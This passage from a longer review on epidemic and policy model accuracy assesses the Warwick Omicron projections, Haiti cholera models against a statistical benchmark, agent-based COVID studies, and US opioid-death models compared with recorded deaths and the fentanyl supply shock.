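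The Warwick projection for Plan B was nearly seven times too high, even though it assumed the policy that England kept and a severity for Omicron almost exactly equal to Keeling and Dyson's later estimate, 49% of Delta's. This weakens the common defence that such numbers were scenarios, not forecasts.

Keeling and Dyson of the Warwick group give four reasons why the peak was lower than the early projections. People with Omicron were infectious for a slightly shorter time, Omicron was less severe than assumed in the worst-case scenarios, and the booster campaign reached more than 850,000 people a day. The fourth reason, which they consider arguably the most important, was a change in behaviour.

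The evidence comes from the share of infections that were Omicron. If Omicron grows at a rate *r*₂ and Delta at *r*₁, Omicron's share follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_2 - r_1)(t - \tau)}},$$

where τ is the day it reaches one half. Until about 13 December the difference between the growth rates was around 0.4 a day, and afterwards it was around 0.2, in all seven regions of England. Caution cuts the transmission of both variants by the same proportion, so if people are infectious for about equally long with either, a halved difference implies that transmission also roughly halved. Keeling and Dyson's full model gave a similar answer. Transmission, allowing for behaviour but not for immunity, fell from about 65% of its pre-pandemic level to about 35%.

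In the simple SIR model, with half the population susceptible and a seven-day infectious period, halving the early growth rate from 0.4 to 0.2 per day lowers the peak in new infections from 4.4% to 1.9% of the population a day. Shortening the infectious period by a third while keeping growth at 0.4 lowers the peak only to 4.1%.

The Warwick scenarios assumed transmission would be 68% of its pre-pandemic level under Plan B and 38% or 26% with extra restrictions. People behaved roughly as the scenarios assumed they would under a short lockdown, although the government never ordered one. Surveys also found more testing and mask-wearing that December, and fewer contacts over Christmas. The data cannot separate the effects of Plan B, fear of Omicron and the school holidays on this change.

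The Spectator Australia noted in January that the Warwick scenario closest to actual admissions had assumed Omicron was only 10% as severe as Delta, while official estimates put it at about half as severe. The low severity made up for the missing change in behaviour, so anyone choosing a scenario by its fit to admissions would have underestimated Omicron's severity.

Signs of the slowdown were visible at the time. The minutes of the *One hundred and first SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 23 December 2021* (2021) record an apparent fall in growth rates that might reflect people reducing their risks before Christmas, but also that infections were still doubling every two to three days in most of the country. *Voluntary risk mitigation behaviour can reduce impact of SARS-CoV-2*, an agent-based study made during the wave, compared runs with and without the precautions people reported taking. So modellers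 could include such behaviour in real time, even if they could not know how long it would last.

More data would not have helped much in December. Keeling and Dyson refitted their model every five days as if complete records had been available, and most of its projections captured the true peak only when it was fitted to data up to 11 January, ten days after admissions had peaked. Modellers working at the time also received no regular data between 18 December and 5 January because of the holidays.

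The Warwick miss can be called a scenario error or a model error, depending on whether behaviour counts as one of the scenario's conditions or as part of the model. Howerton and Lessler note that an assumption that is the same in every scenario can be classified either way, and they recommend deciding which before the results are known. Here it seems fairer to call the miss a model error, because ministers were asking what would happen without further restrictions, and the answer depended in large part on what people would do of their own accord.

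### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010. *Achieving coordinated national immunity and cholera elimination in Haiti through vaccination* (Lee, Chao and colleagues, 2020) compared the work of four modelling teams, who agreed that eliminating the disease would take an extensive nationwide vaccination campaign. Haiti had no confirmed cases from February 2019 to September 2022, although no such campaign took place.

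Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues (2024), in *Informing policy via dynamic models*, reanalysed three of the four models and compared each with a benchmark that contains no epidemiology. The benchmark's expected number of cases each week is *a* + *b* × (the previous week's cases), with negative binomial variation around it. For models of Haiti's ten departments, they fitted one benchmark to each department. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better.

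| Model | Original AIC | AIC after refitting | Benchmark AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: national, with chance events | 6,102 | 5,486 | 5,585 |
| 2: by department, no chance events | 58,747 | 43,927 | 36,961 |
| 3: by department, with chance events and rainfall | 67,723 | 34,734 | 35,945 |

None of the original models fitted as well as the benchmark. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Model 3, because its team had fitted it to only part of the data. Wheeler and colleagues found 32 papers that used epidemic models to study cholera in Haiti, and none had made such a comparison.

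The reanalysis found a different problem in each model. Model 1 mostly needed a longer computer search, though letting transmission drift downwards also helped. Model 2 had been fitted by least squares, so the big early waves dominated the fit, and the quiet final years, which mattered most for elimination, had little influence. Fitting the logarithms of the counts reduced this problem. Model 3 had been fitted to each department separately, using the observed cases in the others, but its projections linked the departments. The parameters therefore came from a different model than the one that produced the projections.

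All the projections also began from the start of the epidemic instead of from the latest data, so a run could enter 2019 with far more infected people than Haiti had. In the original study's supplement, the runs with no cases in 2019 and 2020 also stayed free of cholera until 2022. Wheeler and colleagues started their projections for Models 1 and 3 from states that a particle filter had matched to the data. A similar reset of the state had improved short-range forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths.

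Refitting did not fix Model 2, whose best fit had immunity to cholera lasting 140 billion years. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that this kept people in the model from becoming susceptible again, which probably made up for the vaccination and hygiene programmes that the model left out.

These repairs came after everyone knew that cholera had disappeared, so they do not prove that better statistics would have changed the advice in time. Critics have also blamed unrealistic criteria for elimination, and a country without confirmed cases may still have a few infections. Beating the benchmark is only a minimum requirement, because a model can predict next week's cases well and still be wrong about a vaccine's effect. The benchmark itself can't answer questions about vaccination. The reanalysis left out the fourth model, which was agent-based. *Mathematical Modeling of Endemic Cholera Transmission*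 explains that this model represented every person in Haiti, and Wheeler and colleagues note that its many details were hard to fit to data.

### 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19

*All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026) reviewed 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 published between 2020 and 2023. Only nine (1.7%) aimed to forecast the epidemic under existing conditions, while 294 explored policies or health behaviour. Two thirds claimed to be useful for policy.

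About half of the studies fitted their model to data, and 35% reported some validation, such as comparing the output with observations or with another model. Only 12 (2.2%) described a systematic framework that also included checking the code and testing sensitivity to the inputs. The share of studies reporting validation rose from 22% in 2020 to 43% in 2023. Among studies that claimed to be useful for policy, 41% reported validation, compared with 24% of the others.

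The review counted only what papers reported, and some teams may have checked more than they wrote down. The two reviewers of each paper also agreed on only 74% of the details on average before resolving their differences. These problems are too small to explain the gap between the two thirds of papers that claimed to be useful and the 2.2% with a full framework. There is little published evidence about how accurate most of these models' projections were.

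### Whether forecasting failed

John Ioannidis and colleagues argued in 2022 that COVID-19 forecasting had "failed", citing large gaps between projections and events. Others blamed overconfidence. A widely used American model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation assumed that everyone complied equally with distancing rules, and its intervals were narrow and inaccurate.

Much of the evidence supports the critics, but "failed" is too broad a verdict on the whole effort. The intervals of a typical model in the American scenario hub contained well under half of the observations, and the Omicron projections for England were several times too high. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, case forecasts were also so poor at times that their public release stopped for a while. However, the scenario hub's ensemble had a score for deaths 58% lower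 than the naive model's, where lower is better, and it projected the American Omicron wave well.

Critics also overlook the scenario error in some of their examples. The review describes the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, when a model projected a much larger outbreak than the one that followed and helped to justify slaughtering millions of animals. The slaughter may have made the outbreak smaller, so the difference alone does not show that the model was wrong.

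The usual reply, which goes back to the statistician George Box, is that all models are wrong but some are useful. On this view, policy models are for comparing options, and an error that affects every option equally cancels out in the difference between their results. The many agent-based studies that explored policies without forecasting anything depend on this argument.

The errors cancel only partly. In the example at the start of this section, the model with the wrong R0 projects that cutting contacts by 40% instead of 30% will spare about 13% of the city from infection, when the true figure is 9%. It ranks the two policies correctly but exaggerates the difference by more than 40%. A ranking is enough to choose between policies with similar drawbacks, but the size of the benefit matters if one of them closes schools.

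England's Omicron wave tests the reply directly, because one of the two options, Plan B, happened. The Warwick model projected a January peak of 13,600 hospital admissions a day under Plan B and 1,850 with the strongest restrictions, a benefit of about 11,750. Actual admissions under Plan B peaked at 2,040 a day, so stronger restrictions could not have prevented more than that, and the projected benefit was at least 5.7 times too large. The model was right that restrictions would reduce admissions, but that was never in doubt. Ministers needed to know the size of the reduction to weigh it against the harm of another lockdown.

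This is one comparison by one model, in a month when behaviour changed unusually fast. The American hub's projections would be a better test of the reply, since they informed the 2022 decision to recommend boosters for a wide age range. Howerton and colleagues did not check whether the projected benefits of boosters or of vaccinating children were right. They write that the contrast between scenarios is what matters for such decisions, and they leave testing it to future research.

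States with different vaccination rates could provide that test. Howerton and Lessler's third method estimates how many people would have been hospitalized in each state at the scenarios' low and high coverage. The difference between the two estimates can be compared with the projected benefit. The states must differ enough in coverage, and the statistical model has to account for other differences between them, such as age and earlier infections. The method also requires measured conditions, so it can't be used for the masks and distancing in the hub's early rounds.

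## Policy projections and the fall in US opioid deaths

Models of the US opioid epidemic project much further ahead than the COVID-19 hubs, often by a decade, and the researchers who build them also defend them as tools for comparing policies. Several of their projections can now be checked against recorded deaths, over a period that includes both the largest rise and the largest fall in opioid deaths since at least 1999.

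### SOURCE and its feedback loops

In 2017 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use a model of the whole opioid crisis when it makes decisions about opioids. A rule about one drug can change the use of others. For example, reformulating pills to deter misuse can lead people to switch to more dangerous illicit opioids (*Applied behavioral and decision sciences*). *Modeling the evolution of the US opioid crisis for national policy development* (Lim, Stringfellow and colleagues, 2022) presents SOURCE, the system dynamics model developed in response to this recommendation.

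The stocks in SOURCE are the numbers of Americans aged 12 and over who misuse prescription opioids, use heroin, have an opioid use disorder (roughly, an addiction), receive medication for it, or are in remission (at least a year without the disorder). "Heroin" includes illicit fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that dealers mix into heroin or sell in its place. National surveys did not count fentanyl users separately, so fentanyl enters the model only through its effect on overdoses.

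Four kinds of feedback loop change how fast people move between these stocks:

- **Social influence** is reinforcing. The more people use a drug, the more others start.
- **Perceived risk** is balancing. As overdose deaths rise, fewer people start.
- **Availability** is balancing. The more people misuse prescription opioids, the fewer pills are left on the street for others.
- **Treatment capacity** is balancing. The more patients there are in treatment, the fewer places remain.

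The perceived-risk loop resembles the one in SEIRb and has a large effect. About 228,000 recorded deaths from 1999 to 2020 involved synthetic opioids, but removing illicit fentanyl from the model prevents only 59,000 deaths. This is partly because some of the recorded deaths involved prescription fentanyl, and partly because people in the model are less afraid of heroin without the surge in deaths, so more of them start using it.

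That estimate depends on how strongly people respond to risk, which nobody has measured directly. Of the model's 95 parameters, Lim and colleagues took 42 from published studies, data and experts, and fitted the other 53 to 15 data series for 1999–2020. The model takes another 11 series as inputs, such as fentanyl's share of the heroin supply. It tracks opioid deaths with an average error of about 8%, but underestimates them for 2020. When the team fitted it to 20 artificial datasets, they recovered the true parameters well. In a harder test, they fitted the model to data up to 2012 and projected to 2020, and 72% of the observations fell inside the 95% intervals.

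The model could not reproduce the sharp drop in people starting heroin after 2015 without the perceived-risk loop. That supports the loop, but part of the drop may not be real, because people who switched to fentanyl, or started with it, might not have reported heroin use in surveys.

### Eleven strategies at 20%

*Reducing opioid use disorder and overdose deaths in the United States* (Stringfellow, Lim and colleagues, 2022) uses SOURCE to compare 11 strategies. Each strategy changes one quantity in the model by 20%, phased in over three years from 2022 and then held until 2032. The study uses 20% for every strategy because very few real programmes have measured effects that apply nationwide.

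| Quantity changed by 20% | Effect on yearly opioid deaths |
|---|---|
| Lower excess overdose risk from fentanyl | −14.2% in 2025 |
| Support from people already in remission | −6.1% in 2032 |
| Fewer people returning from remission to the disorder | −5.7% in 2032 |
| More kits of naloxone, which reverses an overdose | −3.4% in 2025 |
| More patients per prescriber of buprenorphine, a treatment medication | about −2% in 2023, then none |
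| Fewer people starting heroin, receiving opioid prescriptions or developing the disorder (three strategies) | at most −2% each |
| Less misuse of other people's prescriptions | −0.4% |
| Less misuse of one's own prescription | −0.1% |
| More buprenorphine prescribers | none |

Over the whole period, lower fentanyl risk prevented 11.3% of deaths, or more than 61,000. No other strategy reached 4%.

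Reducing the excess risk from fentanyl ranks first mostly because the model assumes a 20% cut. Lim and colleagues estimate that in 2020 the risk of a fatal overdose among people with heroin use disorder would have been 84.5% lower without illicit fentanyl. Cutting this excess by 20% lowers their risk by 17% before any feedback loop acts. Including deaths from prescription opioids alone makes the reduction smaller, close to the model's 14.2%. But nobody knows whether a real programme could cut the excess risk by 20%. Test strips can detect fentanyl in a drug, but people then have to change how they use it, and more than half don't.

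For naloxone, the 20% applies to the number of kits, which is easier to deliver. Many kits never reach an overdose, so in the model 20% more kits lead to only about 10% more use. Stringfellow and colleagues warn that the two strategies are not directly comparable. They also tested changes of 10% and 50%, and most effects scaled roughly in proportion. With proportional scaling, if programmes could cut fentanyl's excess risk by only 4%, the peak effect would be about 2.8%, less than the 3.4% from 20% more naloxone kits.

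Other results come from the model's structure. New users take years to develop a disorder, so prevention has little effect by 2032. Fewer opioid prescriptions lead some people to switch to heroin, so heroin use disorder rises slightly at first, then falls below the baseline from about 2028. Adding buprenorphine prescribers makes no difference because, as in reality, many of them treat few patients. At the time, doctors needed a special waiver to prescribe the drug, and half of those who had one did not use it.

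Stringfellow and colleagues also ran all 55 pairs of strategies and several larger packages, and found no strategies that reinforced each other. A package of seven strategies cut total deaths by 21.7%. The fentanyl strategy alone cut them by 11.3%, and the other six together by 11.8%. If these two effects were independent, the combined cut would be 1 − 0.887 × 0.882 = 21.8%. The strategies mostly act on different rates, so their effects multiply almost exactly. One strategy could reinforce another only by removing a limit on it, and the model has few such limits.

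### Three baselines and the recorded deaths

All of these percentages are relative to a baseline. The oldest of the three baselines comes from *Prevention of Prescription Opioid Misuse and Projected Overdose Deaths* (2019) by Qiushi Chen and colleagues, whose model has only three stocks and uses data up to 2015. They assumed that illicit opioids would become steadily deadlier until 2020 and then stabilise. Projected annual deaths rose from 33,100 in 2015 to 81,700 in 2025, with a ten-year total of 700,400. In a pessimistic version, with trends stabilising only in 2025, the total was 1.2 million.

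*Modeling Mitigation Strategies to Reduce Opioid-Related Morbidity and Mortality in the US* (Ballreich, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) fitted a 32-compartment model to data from 2010 to 2018. It projected 484,429 deaths from 2020 to 2029, with a 95% range of about 391,000 to 577,000 and yearly deaths rising only slightly, from 46,735 to 50,300. This is close to assuming that yearly deaths would stay at the 2017 level of 47,600.

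SOURCE has three baseline projections, which differ in the time series supplied from outside the model. Fentanyl's share of the heroin supply was 56% in 2020 and reaches 70%, 81% or 99.5% by 2032, depending on the baseline. Projected total deaths from 2020 to 2032 range from 543,000 to 842,000 across the three.

The table compares the yearly baseline of Ballreich and colleagues with recorded opioid deaths. The 2025 figure is provisional and comes from CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

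| Year | Recorded opioid deaths | Ballreich and colleagues | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 68,600 | 46,735 | −32% |
| 2021 | 80,800 | 47,006 | −42% |
| 2022 | 81,800 | 47,364 | −42% |
| 2023 | 79,358 | 47,768 | −40% |
| 2024 | 54,045 | 48,194 | −11% |
| 2025 | 44,564 | 48,626 | +9% |

Recorded deaths were above the model's 95% range in each of the first four years and inside it in the last two. The match improved because deaths fell back to the model's flat projection. Over the six years, the model projected about 123,000 too few deaths. The ten-year total could still fall within the published range if deaths from 2026 to 2029 average less than about 41,900 a year.

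Chen and colleagues instead projected too many deaths. Their figure of 81,700 for 2025 is almost twice the recorded number, which is far below their 95% interval of 63,600 to 101,700. Assuming that deaths would stay at the 2015 level of 33,100 would have been much closer for that year. Over the whole decade, though, the model was closer than that assumption. About 596,000 people died, 15% fewer than projected and just inside the interval, while 33,100 a year would have given 331,000. In a variant where fewer people start misusing prescription opioids each year, deaths peaked at 75,400 in 2022. Recorded deaths peaked in the same year at only a slightly higher number, but they then fell, while the model had them levelling off.

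Of the three models, SOURCE came closest to projecting the rise and fall in deaths. In 2022, with deaths near their peak, Lim and colleagues wrote that models without feedback, including the other two, might fail to project a coming peak and decline. In their own middle baseline, deaths rose slightly for a few years and then fell, because fewer people were starting heroin. They did not foresee how fast deaths would fall. Opioid deaths dropped by 32% between 2023 and 2024, and a model whose inputs change smoothly until 2032 can hardly produce so sharp a drop. Lim and colleagues had warned that outside shocks could upset the projections. The projected total may still look right, because if deaths stay at the 2025 level, the sum for 2020–2032 will be about 721,000, well inside the model's projected range.

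The fall has since slowed. Deaths from all drugs dropped by 24% from 2023 to 2024, but CDC (2026) estimates a drop of 12.3%, to 67,798 deaths, for the year to March 2026. Trends also differ widely by area. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports increases in 430 counties.

### Why deaths fell

One explanation for the fall is that fewer people are at risk, because many of the most vulnerable have died and fewer people are starting to use opioids. Deaths alone cannot account for a sudden fall. *Public Health Interventions and Overdose-Related Outcomes Among Persons With Opioid Use Disorder* estimates that 5.6 million Americans had the disorder in 2021, so that year's opioid deaths equalled about 1.4% of them. Even if all the deaths had come from a group of 800,000 at the highest risk, that group would have shrunk by only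 a tenth in a year. A drop in new users would also reduce the number of people at risk, but gradually.

A weaker supply of fentanyl could reduce deaths faster. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026), Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue that a major disruption hit the trade in 2023, possibly because the Chinese government acted against the chemicals used to make the drug. Keith Humphreys had worked on SOURCE and his coauthor Harold Pollack on the Ballreich model, but neither model could have projected such a disruption.

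According to Fortune (2026), the purity of fentanyl seized by US authorities rose early in the pandemic and fell after 2022, and more Reddit users in the United States reported a fentanyl "drought" in 2023. Brookings adds that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the fall in deaths had a cause specific to fentanyl rather than a general decline in drug use. The evidence for a link to China is the weakest, because little is known about what the Chinese government did.

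The western states come close to a natural experiment on fentanyl potency. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, measured fentanyl in the urine of people in addiction treatment. From early 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, concentrations fell by 34% to 65% in the Northeast, Midwest and South. In the West they fell by 59% until the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268%, to about 50% above the starting level. Overdose deaths began to rise in several western states in late 2024, as powder was replacing weaker counterfeit pills. Concentrations are only a rough guide to potency because they also depend on how much people take, but the timing is consistent with a link between potency and deaths.

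Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, cautions against attributing the decline to a single cause. In 45 states, the overdose death rate had peaked before mid-2023, so a shock in 2023 cannot have started the decline there. But national deaths were still close to their peak in 2023, and the sharpest slowdown came in 2024 in all four regions. A gradual improvement that a supply shock then accelerated would fit both facts. The Cato Institute also rejects a single-cause explanation and points to safer drug use and wider access to naloxone.

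Naloxone and treatment surely saved lives, but both had been expanding for years while deaths rose. SOURCE gives a rough idea of how much change was needed. If 20% more naloxone kits cut deaths by 3.4%, cutting deaths by 32% in one year would take almost three times as many kits. By the same calculation, fentanyl's excess risk would have to fall by about 45%, whether through weaker drugs or more careful use. The falls in urine concentrations were similar in size, though risk need not fall in proportion to concentration. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the changes that produced the model's results.

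### Connecticut without the drop in potency

Canty, Heimer and colleagues, in *Advancing Understanding of Opioid-Related Overdose Mortality in Connecticut Through Simulation*, tested the explanations with a system dynamics model of one state. They presented it at the 2026 System Dynamics Conference. They fitted the model to 15 data series for 2009–2024, revising its structure over two years, and it reproduced the recent fall in deaths. They then reran history three times, each time without one of the changes:

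| Change removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop in the potency of illicit opioids after 2023 | Deaths keep rising steadily until 2035 |
| Growth in treatment with medication after 2013 | 1.3 more deaths a year, 2014–2035 |
| Growth in naloxone distribution after 2019 | 29 more deaths a year, 2020–2035 |

Canty and colleagues conclude that potency mattered most. But their equations assume a drop in potency, which they included to help explain the fall in deaths. If a model needs that drop to match the data, deaths will stay high when it is taken out. The run without the drop therefore shows how much the modeled deaths depend on the assumption, and cannot confirm that potency fell.

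The other two runs are more informative because they suggest that the recorded growth in treatment and naloxone was too small to produce the decline. This conclusion depends on the model, though, and its estimate that more than a decade of expanding treatment saved only about one life a year is hard to believe. Canty and colleagues say this estimate needs further checking, and they have not yet calculated uncertainty intervals. A stronger test would use measured purity as an input, fit the other parameters to data up to 2022 and check whether the model then projects the fall.

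### Whether the ranking of policies survives

Lim and colleagues say that their scenarios are not precise forecasts. Stringfellow and colleagues describe SOURCE as a guide to the broad targets most likely to make a large difference. On that view, an inaccurate baseline does little harm as long as the policies still rank in the same order.

Percentage effects seem fairly stable across baselines. In the model by Chen and colleagues, a continued fall in prescription opioid misuse prevents 3.8% of deaths under the main baseline and 3.0% under the pessimistic one, which has 72% more deaths. Under both, the model projects that prevention alone would achieve little. In SOURCE, the fentanyl strategy prevents 9% of deaths if fentanyl's share of the supply stays at 56%, and 12.8% if it reaches 100%. No other single strategy reached 4% under the standard baseline. The other six strategies in the package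 together prevent 11.8%, which is more than the fentanyl strategy prevents at the 56% share but less than it prevents at 100%.

The number of lives saved changes much more than the percentage of deaths prevented. Of 100 deaths among people with heroin use disorder, 84.5 are due to fentanyl's excess risk, so cutting the excess by 20% prevents 17. If weaker fentanyl has already halved the excess, about 58 deaths remain, and the same strategy prevents 8. The percentage falls only from 17% to 15%, but a programme with a fixed cost then saves half as many lives for the same money and could rank below a cheaper one.

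Differences in assumed effect sizes can also reverse a ranking without any change in the baseline. Ballreich and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier model by Pitt and colleagues:

| | Ballreich and colleagues | Pitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Naloxone: assumed cut in the share of overdoses that are fatal | 19% | 5% |
| Naloxone: fewer deaths over ten years | 15.4% | 4.1% |
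| Treatment: assumed increase in people starting medication | 232% | 25% |
| Treatment: fewer deaths over ten years | 18.9% | 2.4% |

One model ranks treatment first and the other ranks naloxone first, although they respond almost identically to the same changes. In both, each 1% cut in the fatality of overdoses prevents about 0.8% of deaths, and each 10% increase in people starting treatment prevents 0.8% to 1%. The rankings differ because one team assumed that the number of people starting treatment could more than triple in four years. Changing every factor by the same 20%, as in SOURCE, avoids such guesses, but the ranking then doesn't reflect how hard each change would be to achieve.

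The baseline matters more for the treatment results in SOURCE. Treating more patients per prescriber stops saving lives after 2023 because the number of people with heroin use disorder keeps falling in the baseline, so by 2024 there are enough treatment places for everyone who seeks one. That result would stand if deaths had fallen for the same reason, but if they fell mainly because fentanyl became weaker, the number of people who need treatment may have fallen much less, in which case extra capacity would still be saving lives. Extra capacity would matter most where potency is rising again, as in the West.
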